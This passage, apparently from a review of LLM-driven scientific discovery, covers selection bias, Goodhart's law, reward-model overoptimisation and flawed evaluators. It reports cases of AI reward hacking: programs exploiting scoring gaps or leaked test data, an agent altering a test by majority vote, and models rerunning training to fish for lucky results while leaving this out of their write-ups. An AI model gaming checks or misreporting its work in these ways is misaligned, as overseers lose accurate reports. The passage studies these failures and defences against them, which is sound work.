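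These findings are compatible with the evidence of collapse. The study of 15 models compared them with one another, not with a known better solution, so the best model could still have been stuck. Its runs were also much shorter, at 30 generations of 10 candidates, compared with 5,000 evaluations in Ran and colleagues' molecule searches, and most of the models it tested are now old. Narrowness was also only part of the problem on the molecule task. After the hint, DeepSeek's best molecules still came from only about 2.4 effective scaffolds, but those scaffolds were better.

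The most direct way to tell efficient narrowing from harmful narrowing is to compare the result with a known better solution. An open problem doesn't have one, but a smaller version of it may, as the 62-member network did. Researchers can also repeat the search. If separate runs settle on different ideas and reach different scores, the lower-scoring runs must have stopped short of a better solution. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret because the same model may miss the same ideas every time, so at least one run should use a different model or a classical method.

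A stalled search also allows a direct experiment. Researchers could copy it, let one copy continue as before, and make the other try each of several neglected ideas, say, 20 times, with the same total budget for both. If the second copy regularly got better results, the narrowing was holding the search back. The experiment would also test whether weak first attempts really cause searches to abandon good ideas, which the kernel data can only suggest.

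## When does a higher score stop meaning a better result?

There are three ways a candidate can score higher without being better, though most comparisons of searches assume this doesn't happen. Suppose a search is looking for a program that finds tumours in medical scans, and the score is the share of 100 test scans that the program labels correctly. The winner may suit those 100 scans by luck. The score may measure the wrong thing, since a program that calls every scan healthy does well if few patients have tumours. Or the evaluator may have a flaw, such as leaving the correct labels in the file names, where a program can read them.

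Each cause needs a different remedy. Testing the winning program on 100 new scans would remove the effect of luck on its score. But a program that calls every scan healthy would score well again, and so would one that reads the labels from file names, if the new file names also contain them.

### How much luck adds

The agents in Anthropic's August study tried around 150 methods for each failure and kept the one that scored best. To isolate the effect of luck, suppose all 150 were equally good and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The method with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error.

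Let Φ(z) be the chance that one error is below z standard deviations. The chance that all n errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and averaging z over that density gives its expected size in standard deviations:

∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution. For n = 150 the integral is about 2.65, so the best score is on average 2.65σ too high. If a candidate gets 80 per cent right on average, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best of 150 such candidates would score about 90 per cent.

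There is also a simple upper bound that needs no integral. Let M be the largest error. For any positive t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ n · e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because e^(tM) is one of the n terms e^(t × error), so it cannot exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

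| Equally good candidates | Average error of the best score | Upper bound √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ |
| 150 | 2.65σ | 3.17σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

The bound is much too high for small n, but it shows that this bias grows slowly, less than doubling as the number of candidates rises from 150 to a million.

In a real search, the candidates differ in quality. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, then on average a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is real. With s and σ both at 4 points, the highest-scoring of 150 candidates scores 15 points above average but is only 7.5 points better. It is still the best choice, but its score is too high on average. As a search narrows and its candidates become more alike, s falls, and luck accounts for more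 of each lead.

A fresh test removes this bias because its error played no part in choosing the candidate, and so averages zero. But the test has to redraw whatever was random the first time. Timing a program again redraws the timing noise, but if the program scored well because the 100 test questions happened to suit it, it has to be tested on new questions. The bias also returns if people use the new scores to choose a winner. If a researcher retests five equally good finalists and reports the highest new score, that score is on average 1.16σ too high.

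### Loops that overrate themselves

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in loops where a small language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

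When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. Most changes to a good instruction make it worse, so many of the changes that a loop accepts are harmful ones that scored well by chance. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The loop will accept the change 16 per cent of the time and, when it does, will record an average gain of about 1.6 points even though accuracy has fallen by 3.

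The remedy that needed the fewest extra evaluations, about a tenth more, was to score only the starting and latest instructions on 64 new questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as a typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

Reporting scores accurately does not improve the search, though. The researchers tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, such as requiring the winner to beat the current version on a second set of questions. Over whole runs, none did better than keeping the highest scorer. Selecting on 256 questions instead of 16 led to better instructions for sorting questions by type, but not for school mathematics. It also made no clear difference to GEPA, an existing program that evolves prompts, perhaps because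 shorter tests let GEPA try about ten times as many prompts on the same budget. A small, noisy test can be reasonable for searching, as long as nobody reports its scores as the result.

Economists see the same effect in auctions, where the highest bid for an oil field tends to come from the company that most overestimated the oil. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan drilling leases, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. If some bidders are always too optimistic, the auction favours them as well as those who overestimated by chance. Similarly, if the score in a search consistently favours a certain type of candidate, that type will keep winning, and a fresh test that shares the bias will confirm the result.

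### Goodhart's law

A score with a consistent bias measures something slightly different from what people want. The usual warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score may match what people want across thousands of typical candidates, but a search looks for extreme ones, where the two are most likely to differ.

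Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with a *reward model*, a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human ratings cost too much, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the "true" score. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, generated many answers to each prompt and picked the one that a small model rated highest. As they chose from more answers, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

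For the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how far the selected answers differ from ordinary ones. The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly selection eventually lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a true score of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. That is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

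Luck cannot easily explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors a higher score still means a better answer on average, even though the winner is worse than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the small model's behaviour on unusual answers. For example, it might have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and so keep rewarding length when answers are far too long. Heavy selection did less harm when the reward model had more parameters or was trained on more comparisons.

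More data helps slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same kind of argument as the bound on luck to work out how much improvement a set of comparisons can support. In their model, true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by the data is only 38 per cent higher with a million relevant comparisons (pM) than with a thousand. Once K exceeds that limit, selecting more strictly cannot raise it further, and the search may start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge closely matched the predicted pattern.

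### What should a discovery system optimise?

Most evaluators in discovery loops are programs written by people, but they can have the same problem. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) argue that a research goal is often too vague, and changes too much as people learn, for one fixed score to capture it. A second score written to judge the first would have the same problem. They propose using many imperfect scores at once and adding new ones during the search.

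The test case was 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to set many true-or-false variables so that every three-part condition in a long list holds. The goal was a solver for very large problems, but testing on these took so long that the search could score most solvers only on small ones. An expert's formula fitted a curve to each solver's performance on small problems and extrapolated it to problems with 2,000 variables.

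The formula ranked design 247 second out of 414 solvers, although nobody had tested it on problems with more than 320 variables. Its results on small problems happened to lie almost exactly on a favourable curve. Design 340 had solved most test problems with 1,810 variables, but the formula ranked it only sixth.

A language model wrote 41 further scores, some of which rewarded the largest problem that a solver had actually handled. The system ranked all designs by each score and gave more weight to scores whose rankings agreed with the others. It ignored any score that mostly disagreed with the others, and reduced the weight of older scores by 10 per cent per round. It then ordered the designs by the weighted average of their ranks, which put design 340 first and design 247 in 172nd place. On new problems with 2,560 variables, design 340 took a median of about 655,000 steps, while a tuned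 standard solver had solved fewer than half of the problems after 25 million steps.

Combining scores did not clearly lead to better solvers, though. Two further searches used only the expert's formula. One produced the study's fastest solver, which handled 2,560 variables, while the other reached only 640. A further search with the combined ranking reached 1,280. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that the combined ranking identified a solver whose formula score was too high.

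It also could not detect a bias that all the scores shared. Of the 42 scores, 23 ranked designs in much the same way and together held 74 per cent of the weight. All 42 used results from "planted" problems, which the researchers generate around a hidden solution. On hard random problems without a planted solution, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned standard solver only 71,000. Design 340 was again faster than the standard solver on an easier set, so it is a good solver for some problems. Zhang and colleagues had to test it on a different kind of problem to find its weakness, because the 42 scores could not have revealed it however closely they agreed.

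### Flaws in the evaluator

Sometimes the intended score is sensible, but the code that computes it accepts something it should reject. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several such flaws when they adapted evaluators from earlier work for AgentDiscover. They described recurring patterns and did not audit every evaluator in full, so the list is probably incomplete.

| What went wrong | Task | Score with the flaw | Valid score for comparison | Repair |
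|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator did not check the whole output | reordering the rows of a table | 0.994 | 0.737 | check that every original row is still there |
| The evaluator did not check the whole output | removing noise from a signal | 0.926 | 0.795 | check the length of the signal |
| The candidate's code could affect the scoring | removing noise from a signal | 200 million | 0.795 | compute the score in a separate process |
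| The candidate could read the test data | spreading a model's work over processors | 0.44 (balance) | 0.25 (balance) | remove private data from where candidates run |
| Feedback revealed the test data | spreading a model's work over processors | 0.201 | 0.153 | withhold anything the candidate prints |

In the table task, a program should arrange rows so that neighbouring rows begin the same way, which lets a language model reuse part of its earlier work. The evaluator measured how much work the model could reuse but did not check whether the rows were the original ones. A program that discarded the data and returned the same long row repeatedly therefore scored 0.994, while the best arrangement of the original rows that the researchers found scored 0.737.

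In the signal task, a program that returned only two data points scored 0.926 because the evaluator never checked the length. After the repair, AgentDiscover scored 0.795 and CORAL, its closest rival, scored 0.779. The five systems in the comparison kept their order, but AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016.

The measure was still flawed after the code was repaired. Smoother signals score higher, but the original, noise-free signal has natural ups and downs, so a perfect answer would score only 0.727. All five systems scored higher than that on the corrected evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula so that their results would stay comparable with earlier ones. That is reasonable for comparing search methods on a fixed task, but the highest score does not necessarily identify the cleanest signal.

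Some evaluators ran the candidate's code in the same process that calculated the score, so the code could change the calculation or report its own score. The fix is to run the code separately, accept only its proposed answer in a simple data format, and score that answer in a process that never runs the candidate's code.

Leaks were harder to close. In the processor task, a program has to plan for the next batch of work without knowing what it will be. The agent could not read the file of recorded workloads from its own sandbox, but its programs ran where they could read it. Blocking certain words in the code did not stop them. Programs could also print data from a test, and the harness returned this text to the agent. Because every test used the same workloads in the same order, the agent could then write the answers into later programs. The repaired evaluator gives programs only public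 data and does not return printed text or error messages.

This last repair has a drawback, because error messages help a model fix its code. Evaluators that use new data for every test could safely return more error messages, but their scores would be noisier.

Other teams have found similar gaps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to using these loops for computer systems, describes a program for the same processor task that balanced the load very well by ignoring 97 per cent of the model's components. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a language model's short-term memory to delete. The evaluator did not check how much memory a program kept, so evolution first found a program that deleted nothing. A later run also ended with an invalid winner, from iteration 1,264, and the researchers discarded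 it and went back to the best valid program, from iteration 1,073. They note that they cannot tell from a single run whether even the valid result was more than luck.

### Why more search finds more flaws

A flaw that almost no candidate exploits may seem harmless. But a search keeps the maximum, so one success is enough. If each candidate has a probability p of exploiting a flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates does so is

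1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a one in 100,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and a search of a million is almost certain to find it. Over the same range, the expected error of the best score due to luck rises only from 3.24σ to 4.86σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single score. A larger search therefore increases the error from luck only modestly, but it can make a candidate that exploits a rare flaw the most likely winner.

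The same calculation applies to whole runs. In the scheduling runs of Oved and colleagues, 3 in 120 produced a program that dropped transactions. At that rate, a researcher who keeps the best of 40 runs has a 64 per cent chance of ending up with an invalid program, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single run.

Evolutionary search makes inflated scores more damaging, because high-scoring candidates become parents and pass on whatever inflated their scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the descendants of one such candidate can take over a population and make the rest of the search worthless.

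A more capable proposer may also find flaws that random changes would miss. AgentDiscover scored best on the original signal task because it found the two-point answer, and it scored best again after the repair. The skill that helps an agent find good solutions can also help it find gaps in the test. But other factors matter too. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with a different model, none of the 118 winning programs they checked had dropped a transaction.

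### Which defences work against what?

| Defence | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests on new data | luck and memorised answers | a wrong measure, or a flaw that the new test shares |
| Full validity checks | outputs that break the rules of the task | rules that nobody wrote down |
| Scoring in a separate process | candidates that change or invent their scores | invalid outputs and leaked data |
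| Several measures | weaknesses of a single measure | weaknesses that all the measures share |
| Re-running winners | noise in the run, and false scores if the rerun uses a better check | errors that the rerun repeats |
| Reading the code | tricks that nobody expected | luck, and mistakes by the reader |

The evidence is strongest for full validity checks. Of the five tasks in Oved and colleagues' study, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem had evaluators that checked the whole output, and none of the 120 winning programs for either task was invalid. The evaluators for the other three tasks had gaps, and the search found all of them. On PRISM, the highest-scoring program in 22 of 120 runs answered only about 2 per cent of the requests it should have handled. The researchers excluded these programs by checking the share of requests answered.

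Validity is easy to define for circles in a square, but harder for a program that has to be useful in practice. A strict check can slow the search if it gives every invalid program a score of zero. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends a reduced score instead, so that the search can build on the useful parts of a program that almost works. This is sensible during a run if the penalty is large enough to keep invalid programs from getting the top score and nobody reports an invalid program as the result.

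A hidden test can catch a program that has memorised the answers, as long as people do not also use that test to choose between candidates. The hidden test also needs validity checks.

Re-running winners takes little compute if researchers do it selectively. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-ran a candidate only if it would beat the best valid program so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. But on Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, two winning programs reported false costs, and re-running them gave the same figures because the evaluator calculated the cost from a description of the network that the program itself supplied. The researchers caught this only by comparing that description with the real network. The correction lowered one method's best result from 1.08 times that of independent sampling to 1.05.

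Some systems have a second model read each program. *Effective Harness Engineering* uses an agent that inspects candidates after they pass the evaluator and keeps suspicious ones from becoming parents. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning work, has a judge read the code before it runs and gives detected reward hacking a score of −0.5. This was meant to stop tricks such as shuffling the example answers and submitting them as a solution.

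A reader like this can detect a trick that nobody thought to write a check for, but it can also reject a good idea for looking strange. Using its verdict as a penalty in training makes the verdict part of the score, so training may favour tricks that the reader does not detect. It is safer to keep a second reader out of training and use it only to check the results.

A cruder defence is to throw out scores that look too good. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers inspected Cloudcast programs by hand and found that some used the evaluator's own simulator to choose their answers. Genuine programs reached about 0.010, while the ones using the simulator usually scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every score above 0.015. The cut-off was quick to apply and fitted the cases they had seen, but it would miss a trick that brought a smaller gain and would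 remove a real breakthrough.

Real breakthroughs can look like mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, including both loopholes and genuine discoveries. In one, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made an error. The move helped to win the game and is now part of how people play. Researchers should therefore read and independently test a program with an improbable score before deciding whether to discard it.

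## What do people select, and how well?

Reading a program closely and retesting it takes much longer than generating it, so people can do this for only a few of the candidates a search produces. They have usually made several other choices by then, and a mistake in an early one can spoil everything that follows.

### Five choices

In most discovery projects so far, people have chosen:

- the question, such as how to pack circles or which drugs might treat leukaemia
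- the score, including the checks that make a candidate valid
- the starting directions, meaning the ideas or methods that the search tries first
- the shortlist of candidates that get a closer look
- the results worth replicating, which get an independent repeat or a larger test

Companies still describe these choices as human jobs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's staff set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. But models have begun to make each of the five choices in at least some projects.

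In the *Station* system, agents choose their own research directions. The supervisor in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) is also a model, and its instructions forbid it to suggest questions or topics. Its main task is to keep each agent on its chosen direction for at least 60 time steps, so that agents don't give up too early.

Models can also write the scoring program. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Sakana AI that turns a researcher's written brief into a starting program and an evaluator. The system can handle simple tasks such as circle packing but can fail on larger ones, so Lange and colleagues prepared the tasks for their main comparison by hand.

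The other three choices are more automated. The agents in Anthropic's August study found their own starting directions in the literature, Google's co-scientist ranks hypotheses before experts see them, and the 936 agents that reviewed one another's work also decided which results to rerun. People still decide which results go into a laboratory or a product.

Some designers deliberately leave a choice to people. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), one agent suggests hypotheses and the scientist picks which one to test in the next round. Before choosing, the scientist can question *audit agents*, which can read the code and logs and explain what the system has done so far.

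### A shortlist of 65

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are real advances. A test passes 80 per cent of the real advances and 5 per cent of the rest. The shortlist then has 65 candidates, of which 16 are real advances and 0.05 × 980 = 49 are false ones. Only about 25 per cent of the shortlist is real, even though the test rejects 95 per cent of the false candidates.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It passes 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 of the real advances and 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 of the false ones, so about 84 per cent of the remaining candidates are real. It examines only 65 candidates, so each examination can cost 15 times as much as in the first round without exceeding that round's total. However, the two tests together lose about 7 of the 20 real advances.

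The second test adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, because all 65 candidates pass again. A partial overlap reduces the benefit. If 10 of the 49 false candidates passed the first test because of a weakness that the second test shares, all 10 pass again, along with about 2 (5 per cent) of the other 39.

| Stage | Real advances | False candidates | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
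| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After a second, independent test | 12.8 | 2.45 | 84% |
| After a second test that shares 10 of the first one's mistakes | 12.8 | 11.95 | 52% |
| After a second test that makes all the same mistakes | 16 | 49 | 25% |

So the second test helps more by being different from the first than by being strict. Likewise, a human reader may not add much after a model judge if both read only the same write-up.

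Selection also gets harder when a search produces more candidates but no more real ones. With another 1,000 candidates, none of them real, the first shortlist grows to 115, of which only 14 per cent are real. After the second, independent test, 72 per cent of the remaining candidates are real, instead of 84 per cent.

### Leaving the choices to agents

If agents could make these choices well, people would have much less to do. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. People had recently solved the same problem with a technique in which a language model learns from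 its own mistakes, but neither of the tested models had seen their paper.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after an adjustment for time and for gains that broke the task's limits. The remaining gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5's gain at 2 per cent, which is no real improvement.

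Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck, and their written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both models also explained in detail mechanisms that did very little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work. Someone choosing projects by reading the write-ups could easily have shortlisted both.

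Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, even though people had already shown that the technique worked. The searches in the kernel study also often discarded promising approaches that started slowly.

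### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that, unlike Epoch's task, had no score. The questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was prepared for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus graphics processors for experiments. The original researchers reviewed Claude's papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

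The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The agents did worse at choosing among those ideas. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

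The agents got the criticism they needed but failed to work out which parts of it mattered. A model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered most serious, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports.

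The results don't show that the model reviewers were good judges. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Their study has other limits. It covers only two questions, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had no option to submit nothing. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge. The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

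Neither this study nor Epoch's main comparison used the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have reduced its performance in Epoch's test.

Epoch has also tested whether models could take over its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

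### Which research tasks can agents do?

Research consists of many different jobs, and a single success rate can't show how performance varies among them. Epoch AI divided the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current models automate it.

OpenAI has measured some of these differences on tasks its staff gave to agents. In a second report titled *Research acceleration*, from November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

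These figures describe tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably because they thought the agents might manage them, so success on a random sample of research tasks would probably be lower. Whether people can check the result doesn't explain the differences by itself, since people can test serving code too.

Heavy use of agents creates more work for human selectors even when the success rate is high. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up $23,000 of agent use in a day. At a success rate of 46 per cent on the longer tasks, more than half of the results are unfinished or wrong, and someone has to identify them.

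### Ranking results by surprise

AutoDiscovery, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and university researchers, helps people shortlist results. The user supplies a data set but no question. The system proposes hypotheses, writes code to test each one on the data, and ranks the results by how much they change a model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, measure belief by asking the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the result. If it answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, its two beliefs are the distributions

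before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and Beta(a, b) has an average of a / (a + b). *Bayesian surprise* is the distance from the first belief to the second,

∫ after(θ) · ln(after(θ) / before(θ)) dθ

where θ is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5.

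Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. Its average belief falls from 0.75 (9/12) to 0.45 (10/22), which crosses 0.5, and the surprise is about 2.4. If it had still answered "true" three times after the test, the result would not have counted, because the average would have stayed above 0.5, at 0.55 (12/22). Strong confirmation of something the model already believed doesn't count either.

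A tree search selects what to test next, scoring each branch by its share of surprising results. On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per data set, this found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising results than other methods, including independent sampling. The limit was on hypotheses, not tokens, so the methods' token use may have differed. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, human experts were surprised by 67 per cent of the results classed as surprising for the model.

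That is a useful filter, but errors in the analysis also produce surprising results. Suppose the model's initial belief is right 90 per cent of the time and the analysis is right 95 per cent of the time. A result contradicts the model's belief either because the belief was wrong and the analysis right (0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of cases) or because the belief was right and the analysis wrong (0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent). Nearly a third of the surprises are therefore errors, although only one analysis in twenty is wrong. Ranking by surprise moves these errors to the top of the list along with the discoveries.

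### Students with a list of leads

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes ten teams of University of Washington students who used AutoDiscovery on materials data for several weeks in spring 2026 and had to judge its results. One team's results suggested that routine battery health tests may make batteries wear out faster. This was only a correlation, so a controlled experiment would be needed to find out whether the tests cause the wear.

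Another team was building proteins that switch on only in light, which requires inserting a light-sensitive segment in the right place. AutoDiscovery suggested that the successful designs held the segment at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The students found that this fitted their own laboratory results for every design they had tested. It also matched a known principle of protein binding, which makes it more believable but less novel.

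When a team used the tool on 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor designs, about half of the hypotheses it produced were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. On real reactor measurements it produced about 15 possible leads, which the students checked for physical sense and compared with published work. The team blamed the simulated data for the poor results, because the tool's measure of surprise depends on the model's information about the real world. Simulated data can't be the whole explanation, since another team used six million polymer simulations and found an apparent exception to an old rule for estimating an atom's charge.

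Ai2 reports that the students found AutoDiscovery most useful for ideas they would not have thought to test. Ai2 did not report what share of the leads held up in further work, so the classroom projects are better evidence of how people use a list of leads than of how accurate the list is.

### What people changed in an AI-written paper

The Agentic Scientist does more of the work, from running experiments to writing a paper. Lange and colleagues used an early version to extend *error diffusion*, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method, which passes corrections backwards through a network. People chose the research direction, the benchmarks and the first rubric. One rule in the rubric prohibited secretly using backpropagation, so a high score counted as progress only if the program also followed the idea behind the research.

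The system found a way to extend the technique from two categories to many and wrote a manuscript. People then checked the code, the figures and every reference. They removed citations that did not support the text and added the original work on error diffusion, which the system had left out. They also corrected the conclusions. They found that the new method performed comparably to the standard one, so they changed "significantly exceeds" to "on par".

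The researchers added 664 words and deleted 405 after their own check of the paper, then submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Three independent reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted it as a talk. The researchers then added another 1,329 words and deleted 630, mostly to clarify the method and make the claims more precise. The reviews prompted about twice as many additions as the team's own check, which is some evidence that a second group of selectors notices different things.

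In other experiments, an agent had to improve how a small model learns mathematics. In two of three runs with one set-up, it also changed the test by letting the model answer several times and take a majority vote, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not require the test to stay the same, so the automatic checks (the evaluator and the rubric) did not flag the change. The researchers found it when they went through the programs by hand.

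A model reviewer would not have been an adequate substitute. Across 70 runs on five tasks, its scores for the finished papers correlated at 0.44 with the methods' performance. If the relationship is roughly linear, performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the scores.

### Errors that people are likely to miss

In these examples, people found the errors once they looked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that people checking AI safety research will often miss errors, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on questions that nobody can test directly, such as whether a very capable AI would behave safely in a situation where it could do serious harm. People have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results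 imply. The paper calls such work a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

AI-written research could be harder to check than human research for several reasons. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Later arguments may be too difficult for people to follow, and the volume of research could lead reviewers to read too quickly.

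They worry most about correlated errors. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but that all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a study has a 90 per cent chance of looking reassuring if it is safe and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. Ten reassuring results from independent studies would reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to 1 / (1 + 1.8¹⁰), or about 0.3 per cent. If the ten always come out the same way because of their shared assumption, they count as one study, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 1.8), or 36 per cent. Someone who treated them as independent would be badly overconfident, even if all ten papers were honest and correctly carried out.

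Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and so are people who trained in the same field. They can therefore miss the same errors, as two tests with the same blind spot do, but on a larger scale. An agent could pick the few most important papers for people to study properly, but people would then have to trust its choice, which is itself hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that agents condense a body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much they had captured.

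The argument is strongest where people would discover a mistake too late. Scientists have often corrected errors because later experiments exposed them, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The argument applies much less to a new circle packing, which anyone can verify, or to a rule for managing a data centre, which a company can switch off if it performs badly.

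### Is checking still the easy part?

Wen and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who ran the April study, are more optimistic about current work. They report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They think the main difficulty is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests for them.

This contradicts Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears to. The April agents worked on a problem with a clear score, and their methods used ideas that the researchers already understood. Wen and colleagues themselves expect agents rewarded only for results to produce methods that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

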